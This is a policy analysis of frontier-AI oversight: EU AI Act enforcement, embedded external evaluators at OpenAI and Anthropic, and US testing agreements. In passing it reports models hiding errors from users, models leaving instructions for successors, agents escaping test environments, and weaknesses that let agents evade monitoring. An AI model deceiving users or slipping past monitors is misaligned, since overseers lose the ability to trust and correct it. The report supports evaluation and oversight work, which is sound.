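A usable code probably helped those duties start on time. The comparison is weaker evidence that company involvement was the reason, since industry is also heavily involved in writing the standards that were late. The Code had a small group of experts in charge, a deadline, and a Commission that could impose its own rules if they failed. It also concerned a few dozen companies, whereas the high-risk rules affect businesses across the economy and depend on authorities in 27 countries. The EU was also under pressure to reduce the burden on business, so better preparation might not have prevented the delay.

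The critics are probably right that companies' participation made some of the Code's requirements easier to meet. But this did less damage than weakening the statute would have, because the Commission can apply Article 55 directly where the Code falls short. That protection depends on the AI Office having enough staff and being willing to disagree with a text the Commission has endorsed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

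The AI Office could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models during the first year they applied. It spent that year supporting companies, receiving information and holding technical discussions about compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so a lab's new model can be subject to the duties while an older one is still exempt.

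The EU AI Act Newsletter reported in October 2026 that more than 30 companies had received information requests. If the requests all concerned general-purpose models, some must have gone to companies outside the Code, since it has fewer than 30 signatories. This suggests that the AI Office is looking at the whole market. But a request for information is only an early step. The Commission has to send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before it can impose a fine.

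The Newsletter also covered criticism of the pace of enforcement and the AI Office's staffing. Early caution is reasonable because a badly prepared case could fail in court and discourage later ones. But a lab may release several models during an investigation, and a fine for inadequate testing of the first would not undo harm from the others.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel can help the AI Office interpret test results and warn it about dangerous models, but it cannot do the daily work of reading 30 companies' replies and checking whether their tests were sound. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently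 struggle to provide.

The Omnibus has given the AI Office a wider supervisory role since 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office now supervises most AI systems that companies build on their own models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect those companies' premises in the EU. The Omnibus also requires the Office to have "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on later budget decisions.

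Staffing matters to the Code because a signatory's report is useful only if somebody can judge it. For example, a lab might report that its model gives little help with bioweapons when its testers spent two days on the question and never removed the model's safeguards. An expert would see the problem quickly. If no expert reads the report, the public benefits little more than it would from an unenforced promise, even though the lab still gets the benefits of signing.

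### The AI Pact and the delayed duties

The European Commission has also used voluntary pledges to prepare companies for duties that do not yet apply. Through its AI Pact, it holds webinars and workshops for sharing experience and invites companies to make pledges. More than 230 companies have done so since September 2024, according to the Commission. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as banks, carmakers and telecoms firms, but not Anthropic or Meta.

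Each company promises to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI, identify systems that the Act is likely to class as high-risk, and promote knowledge of AI among its staff. More than half also made pledges on subjects such as human oversight and labelling deepfakes. The pledges have no legal force. The Commission invited the companies to report publicly on their progress after a year but did not make this a condition of membership.

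A pledge of this kind can make a later law easier to apply. A bank that lists its high-risk systems two years early has time to replace any that could never comply, and the AI Office can learn from the bank's questions where the guidance is unclear. But the number of signatures is weak evidence of these benefits, because a company that was already preparing for the law could sign without changing its plans.

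The delay to the high-risk rules made the Pact more important and probably less effective. Companies that signed in 2024 expected the first high-risk duties to apply in less than two years, but the delay extended that to more than three. The pledge substitutes for the law during the extra months, but companies have lost the approaching deadline that gave them a reason to act on it. A manager who wants money for compliance work can no longer point to a deadline in 2026.

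The rule on staff training changed more permanently. The Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support such knowledge, partly because a strict requirement did not suit every kind of company. Legislators also cited the burden on small companies. The voluntary pledge on the same subject remains, but there is no evidence that legislators weakened the duty because of it.

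Other duties took effect roughly on schedule. The requirement to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Act provides for voluntary codes on this subject too, and the Commission can impose common rules if it finds one inadequate.

### Whether EU practice spreads beyond Europe

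The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It does not require the company to treat customers outside the EU the same way. How far EU practice spreads therefore depends largely on whether a single global policy costs companies less than separate policies for the EU and elsewhere.

Using one testing policy worldwide usually costs a lab less than keeping separate ones. If a lab tests whether a model can help make bioweapons before releasing it in the EU, the results also apply to the same model sold in the United States. The lab also has to secure its servers outside Europe, because a thief who copies the weights from a server in Iowa gets the same model that Europeans use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's Safety and Security chapter may indicate the norms that will shape what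 is expected of frontier developers worldwide.

Companies can more easily keep their paperwork and products for Europe separate from those for other places. A company's reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the public in other countries learns little from them. A company can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta's licences for some of its Llama models that can process images withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier said it would not release such models there because European regulation was unpredictable.

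Company frameworks give mixed evidence of the EU's influence. The Future of Life Institute noted fuller frameworks, but these came as deadlines approached in both Europe and the United States, so it is unclear how much the EU contributed. METR's sample framework shows that a single document can cover both the Code and California's law, which should encourage companies to adopt one policy. But Anthropic dropped its broad commitment to pause from its worldwide policy in February 2026, after it had signed the Code.

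The hardest case would be a model that failed a lab's own EU risk assessment. The Commission could keep the model off the European market but could not stop the lab from selling it in the United States. If the lab sold it there and somebody sued, the lab's own finding that the model was too dangerous for Europeans could become evidence against it. That gives a lab a reason to hold the model back everywhere, or to be less candid in the assessment.

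## What evaluations arranged by the labs contribute to required assessments

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, but a provider can do the testing itself. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access to their offices and internal systems, under agreements that no law required. A regulator could use these evaluators' findings, or it could decide that their work makes its own evaluation unnecessary.

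### Who controls an evaluation

How useful an evaluation is to a regulator depends partly on who chose the evaluator, who paid for the evaluation, who decided what to test and who could publish the results.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lab's own tests | The lab | The lab | The lab | The lab |
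| Evaluators a lab invites | The lab | The lab, donors or the evaluator | The lab and the evaluator, by negotiation | The evaluator, often after the lab has reviewed the text |
| A public institute with voluntary access | The government, if the lab agrees | Taxpayers | The institute, within the access it gets | The institute, within its agreement with the lab |
| An assessment that a regulator orders | The regulator | Usually the regulator | The regulator | The regulator, within confidentiality rules |

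A lab knows its own model best and can start testing months before anybody else sees it. But its testers work for a company that may lose money if their results delay a release.

Outside evaluations help only as far as their terms allow. When the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual guardrails and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the published account, and readers can't tell what, if anything, that review changed.

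Money is less of a problem for METR. It takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individuals, foundations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But an evaluator that the lab doesn't pay still needs the lab's permission to test the next model, so it has a reason to soften a harsh report if publishing it would mean losing access.

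The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and helps fund METR, doesn't need the labs' money, but it relies on them for access because no statute lets it compel a lab to hand over a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with the institute and its US counterpart as voluntary agreements. In late 2024 the two institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of weapons that a private evaluator may lack.

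A regulator with legal powers can fine a lab that refuses access, and the lab has no say over who does the testing. But the regulator needs people who can do the testing, and many of them currently work for the organisations that labs invite to test their models.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the labs

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this access is too limited and comes too late. A lab may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

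OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who can read training records might find such instructions directly, while one who can only send questions to the finished model would have to guess that the behaviour exists and then provoke it.

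Apollo Research sells evaluations and would benefit if labs embedded more evaluators. But its argument about internal use is hard to dispute, since a test just before release can't prevent harm that has already happened inside the company.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published principles for such work, which included giving a company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own policy, because the public could safely learn of that at once.

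On 16 November the company announced its first four embedded assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their remits differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
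| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet final | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Its own report, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
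| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, with "deep access" that neither party has defined | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. It can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward, so it is a sensible stage to check for problems.

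Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their overseers, that strong tests cannot provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Splitting a vague assurance of safety into these claims makes it testable. If training records show rewards for disabling a monitor, the first claim is false even if nobody has seen a model disable one since.

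The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments give the assessors some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't withhold information simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may explain publicly how limits on its access affected its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar right to report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and its complete findings, including the parts it can't publish, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

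These publication terms are better than those of a pilot that summer, when METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

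### The complaint about access

Many researchers say the November programme falls well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine.

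Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who thinks a manager hid a bad test result would probably not contact Apollo.

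Apollo also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments, as the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is probably the most important gap for a regulator. All four are mostly evaluations of models, tests and monitoring rather than audits.

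Three safety employees whom OpenAI recently fired also accuse the company of retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for evaluators who investigated the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Another, Mikita Balesni, says outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. All three had seen the earlier work with evaluators from the inside, though being fired may lead them to judge OpenAI harshly.

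OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the assessors have access to the tools and models most relevant to its main safety claims.

The reply is partly fair, because nobody has settled how to run such a programme and a lab has good reason to begin with a few people and a narrow question. But it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access before anybody had worked out the details, or why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than those Anthropic had given METR a month earlier.

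### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can question a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers.

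Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public.
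- METR is in the third, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

When Anthropic says that independent evaluators have reviewed its work, those evaluators may have different rights to publish, depending on their tier. Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing a finding that the company's tests of whether a model can help with pathogens were too easy, but METR could publish a similar finding about tests for loss of control without asking permission.

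NDTV's account also shows that both programmes let the labs choose their own reviewers, which is a weakness. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, which suggests that evaluators have some bargaining power, at least while labs want to show that their promises are sincere.

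### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

OpenAI's point about missing standards is weaker because more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had proposed some two months earlier. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, asks that:

- evaluators have full editorial control, no significant other business with the lab, and no payment that depends on their findings;
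- each lab embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree;
- evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to a time-limited process for redacting narrow categories of information;
- labs not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive such conclusions;
- evaluators get access equal to that of the lab's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

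METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes fairly close to what the letter requests. It falls short most clearly in excluding model architecture, which could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI has met the letter's request for several organisations but not its request for access. The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models is also stricter than the letter allows.

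Goodfire's and Accenture's close ties to the labs raise questions about their independence. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined, and much of Goodfire's work will help OpenAI debug its own training. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Both firms may do excellent technical work, but a regulator should be slower to rely on their conclusions about the labs they work with.

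Staff from Transluce and METR signed the letter in a personal capacity, and evaluators would benefit from the access and the secure funding it requests. These conditions are still reasonable, because auditors in other industries also need access to their clients' records and protection from retaliation.

### What European law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider to test its model but doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves.

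A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable model whose risk the signatory has already found acceptable. The second is when the signatory looked early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

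Under the Code, outside evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time. It also includes any available reports from them in its own report to the AI Office, or explains why it had no outside evaluator. These evaluations therefore become part of the evidence for compliance, although the signatory still chooses the evaluator.

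Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, through the AI Office. It can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act when the provider has supplied insufficient information, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses.

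A voluntary evaluator and an Article 92 evaluator might therefore run the same test. But if the lab refused to supply a version of the model without safeguards, a voluntary evaluator such as Transluce could report the refusal and explain how it weakened the conclusions, while the Commission could penalise the lab.

### What METR's work at OpenAI could prove

OpenAI signed the Code and sells its models in the EU, so it could submit METR's findings to the AI Office. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within it, search the records and do experiments to draw out bad behaviour. The table compares this remit with OpenAI's main European duties.

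| Duty under the Act or the Code | Could METR's report help to meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Partly. METR will test saved versions from one run, which may differ from the model on sale |
| Assess the risk of losing control of the model | Yes. This is the subject closest to METR's remit |
| Assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Very little |
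| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Possibly, for loss of control |
| Decide whether the risks are acceptable | It supplies evidence, but OpenAI must decide |
| Reduce the risks | It can show what OpenAI's monitors missed, but OpenAI must fix them |
| Report serious incidents | Only if METR comes across one, and OpenAI would still have to report it |
| Protect the model from theft | No |
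| Publish a training-data summary and adopt a copyright policy | No |

Suppose METR finds that in 2% of the episodes it examines, the model hid a failed task from the monitoring system. OpenAI would have to check whether the released model does the same, change the training or the monitor, and test again. It could then give the AI Office METR's report and its own account of the fix. If OpenAI had removed the relevant page from the public version, the Commission would have the power to demand the original.

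A report that found no problems would prove much less. OpenAI chose the run, and it concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly and had asked to study incidents inside the company. Finding nothing in the largest run would also be weak evidence about a smaller run that used a riskier method.

METR's usual approach also differs from the Act's. METR (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk of losing control at each company as a whole, whereas the Act requires testing of each model. METR's approach may be better at finding danger, since one badly monitored internal system can undo the benefit of carefully testing another. But OpenAI would still have to show how the findings applied to the model it wanted to sell.

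An evaluation could also come too late to inform the decision to release a model. If OpenAI released a model in January and METR finished its report on it in March, the report might still help OpenAI to monitor the model, which the Code also requires.

### When a regulator treats a report as a verdict

An evaluation arranged by a lab could displace a required one if a regulator accepts its result without asking what the evaluators could not see. For example, an AI Office official supervising 30 companies might read that METR found no serious misbehaviour at OpenAI and move on to a lab that had no outside evaluator.

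The words "no serious flaw found" could mislead readers because the same wording could appear in reports that provide very different levels of assurance. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw. If an evaluator with limited access would find it half the time, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 5%. If fuller access let the evaluator find it 90% of the time, a clean report would lower the chance to about 1%. If such flaws are outside the agreed scope, the chance stays at 10% however carefully the evaluator works.

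This is one reason to value evaluators' right to explain limits on their access. An official who reads that Apollo asked for certain records and OpenAI refused knows which records to request. OpenAI's lawyers had earlier approved METR's text, which gave an official less reason to trust that it would mention such a refusal.

The wording of Article 92 could also make this problem worse. To check compliance, the Commission can evaluate a model only if the information it already has is insufficient. A lab with several reassuring reports could delay an evaluation by arguing that the Commission already has enough information, though that argument shouldn't succeed if the reports all concern one training run. The restriction doesn't apply when the Commission is investigating systemic risk.

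As a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on the nuclear industry's own accreditation of training programmes, instead of the requirements Congress had asked for, until a court intervened. The accreditation was probably sound, but operators who ignored it would not necessarily have been penalised.

Critics of Anthropic's programme compare it to accounting, where auditors have been lenient with clients who pay them and can replace them. The comparison is imperfect for METR, which accepts no money from labs, and fits better for a consulting firm that wants a long relationship with the company.

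Even a correct finding may have no effect. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, said that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant people about failed tests, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The assessors at OpenAI can take a dispute over access as far as its board's safety committee, but they can't stop a release.

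### When labs take the available experts

Few people can carry out third-party assessments, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few organisations can do so rigorously and securely. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI use 12 specialists between them, and METR and Apollo would also be obvious organisations for a regulator to ask for help.

An official evaluation might have to wait until these people are free. Some might be ineligible, because experts the Commission appoints under Article 92 must be independent of AI providers. Someone who has just spent four months at OpenAI, with access that the company can withdraw, might struggle to show that. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also provide for cool-off periods and conflict disclosures, which could further limit where they work next.

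A shortage of qualified evaluators would also weaken the Code. If the largest labs have booked every qualified team, a smaller signatory could truthfully report that its public call found no evaluators. The exception in Appendix 3.5 would then allow it to release its model with no outside evaluation, provided it left a wider margin for error.

Demand for evaluators may grow faster than supply. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Investment on the scale that Anthropic and Accenture expect could train many more people, so a shortage in 2026 might not last. But evaluators whose training a lab paid for may prefer to keep working for labs, particularly if public agencies pay less.

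The existing teams are small for the task, and a regulator with a few generalists on its staff would do worse. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and had six days on site. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

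### How voluntary evaluations help a regulator

The evaluators also learned from the six-day voluntary investigation that an official one will need more time, and that people must check what the AI agents report. It is better for regulators to have these lessons before the first Article 92 case, when a lab's lawyers would attack every mistake.

Voluntary work also produces methods. A regulator could put Apollo's four claims to any lab, along with the list of records needed to check them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing valid tests. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to describe its terms at OpenAI. If evaluators adopt it widely, an official will be able to see quickly whether a lab restricted a test.

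In their summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several ways in which AI agents could have escaped OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards. Because these findings are specific, the AI Office can now ask every other lab whether its monitoring has similar weaknesses. It should also ask OpenAI for proof of the fixes, because METR and Redwood had not verified them.

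People who have worked inside a lab know which records exist and which to request. An official without that experience might ask for "all safety tests" and receive 10,000 pages, while a former embedded assessor would ask for the monitoring records from one week of one training run. A regulator that hires them gains knowledge it could not easily acquire by itself, as long as it does not ask them to judge labs where they recently worked.

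Labs that admit evaluators voluntarily may also have less reason to oppose a law requiring them to do so, since they already bear much of the cost. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators. How much the bill would add to voluntary arrangements depends on whether it guarantees the access and publication rights that evaluators have had to negotiate.

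### A public repository of risk assessments

Much of what evaluators learn stays with the lab that invited them. A declaration that France led in Paris in November 2026 could make some of it public. According to Global News, its signatories promised to work on a public repository of non-sensitive information about AI risk assessments, in a standard format so that people can compare models. They also promised "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI.

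Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain were among the first governments to endorse the declaration. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere joined them.

A common format would be useful because labs now report on different tests, run in different ways. If two labs both claimed that their models gave little help with bioweapons, the repository could show that one had outside biologists test a model without safeguards for a month, while the other asked its own staff to try the public version for two days. Officials and journalists could make that comparison without any secret information, but only if each entry recorded who did the test, what access they had and what the lab removed, as well as the result.

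Limiting the repository to non-sensitive information will leave gaps. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, for example, would keep results about internal-only models out of any public database. A company could also submit its reassuring assessments and describe the worrying ones as sensitive. The AI Office would still need its power to demand documents, but it could use the repository to decide where to start.

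The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The signatories also called on governments to develop legal frameworks for AI, so they did not present the repository as a replacement for those frameworks. A law could make the repository much more complete by requiring every lab to file its assessments there.

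## The White House Accord and the planned industry standards body

No US federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model before selling it or to file a risk assessment. Instead there is an executive order, a set of testing agreements with a government centre, and the Accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Three of the six also plan a standards body of their own. If a company breaks one of its promises, a federal agency might be able to bring a case under a consumer protection law that predates AI.

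### Testing before release under the June order

President Trump set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to review new models before their release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) links the change to models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that can find security flaws extraordinarily fast.

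Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, mostly concerns the danger of AI models being used for hacking. The text in the Federal Register directs several agencies to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside that wording.

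Developers can lend the government a covered model for up to 30 days. BGR notes that the draft Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that tech industry leaders besides David Sacks reportedly called Trump before he postponed the signing. If those calls explain the shorter period, the industry got it by lobbying, without having to promise anything in return. The rest of the order changed little, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical.

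The order doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, although it is the obvious body to examine the models. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and they only have to consult the Commerce Secretary. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's existing testing agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so they cover dangers that the order's classified test does not.

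The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), it wrote that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The public could not read it, and still couldn't on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieces together the main terms from Axios's reporting and from people familiar with the process:

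- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but officials have not clearly defined either condition.
- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, rather than early versions.
- A mixture of administration officials does the review, with no single agency in charge.
- During the review the model stays in a secure environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees have limited use of it.

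The limit on employees' use of the model is potentially the strictest of these terms. Few rules restrict how a lab uses an unreleased model in-house. But the limit also gives labs a reason not to volunteer, because a lab that relies on its newest model to write code might lose it for a month while a rival that submits nothing keeps working.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would exempt the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

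Two critics who otherwise disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework because Congress needed it to write guardrails into law. In Wildeford's aviation example, legislators could turn industry practice into rules because they could see what airlines did. Congress can't do the same with a framework it hasn't read, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed it.

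### The Accord's four layers

The Accord is public. It has one page of text and one of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to set up four "layers of controls and audits". The wording in the table follows the extracts in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and The Western Journal, and the dates come from CNA's report on the 3 December meeting.

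| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date | What the text leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | What makes controls "robust", and which results should stop a release |
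| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can overrule managers who want to launch |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls operate as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what they can see and who reads the report |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee and the chief executive disagree |

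The first layer's controls apply during training, unlike the red-teaming that companies promised in 2023, so the controls should also cover a model that a company never sells. The promise about hacking followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments.

In other ways the Accord is less demanding than the Seoul commitments, because it doesn't require any threshold at which a company must stop. Signatories must monitor their models and fix "issues", but they choose what counts as an issue.

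The third layer depends heavily on the words "as intended", because the auditor checks the lab against its own plan, as many audits do, and the Accord sets no minimum for that plan. If a lab intends to review 1% of its agents' activity for signs of hacking, an auditor who confirms that it does so has done what the Accord requires, even if any competent expert would recommend 50%.

The fourth layer will probably work better at some companies than at others. Independent directors can ask management awkward questions, and a written report makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance later. But Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who pressed him too hard.

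The Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law, but this commits nobody to support a bill. It also suggests that a future law should contain the same steps, which would let each company choose its own auditor. Yet the signatories call the controls "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". If they mean this, companies that haven't signed should probably have to adopt the controls too.

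### The timetable agreed in December

The Accord's text set no timetable, so for two months nobody could have called a signatory late. Adding dates was an improvement because outsiders can now tell whether a company has missed one. The carmakers' 140-gram target was useful for the same reason, even though they missed it. By early January, journalists will be able to ask each company to name its auditor.

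Companies must hire auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor who starts in early January may have little to audit for the first month. The board committees should also meet by the end of January, so they will probably review plans and contracts rather than findings about whether the controls work. The companies have not committed to a date for the first audit report.

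The companies also say only that they "will aim" to hold the committee meeting. That may just be caution about directors' schedules, and a delay until February would do little harm. A more serious weakness is that the standards are "internal". Six companies could each meet the January deadline with a different standard, and the weakest might describe what the company already did.

### Who may audit a lab

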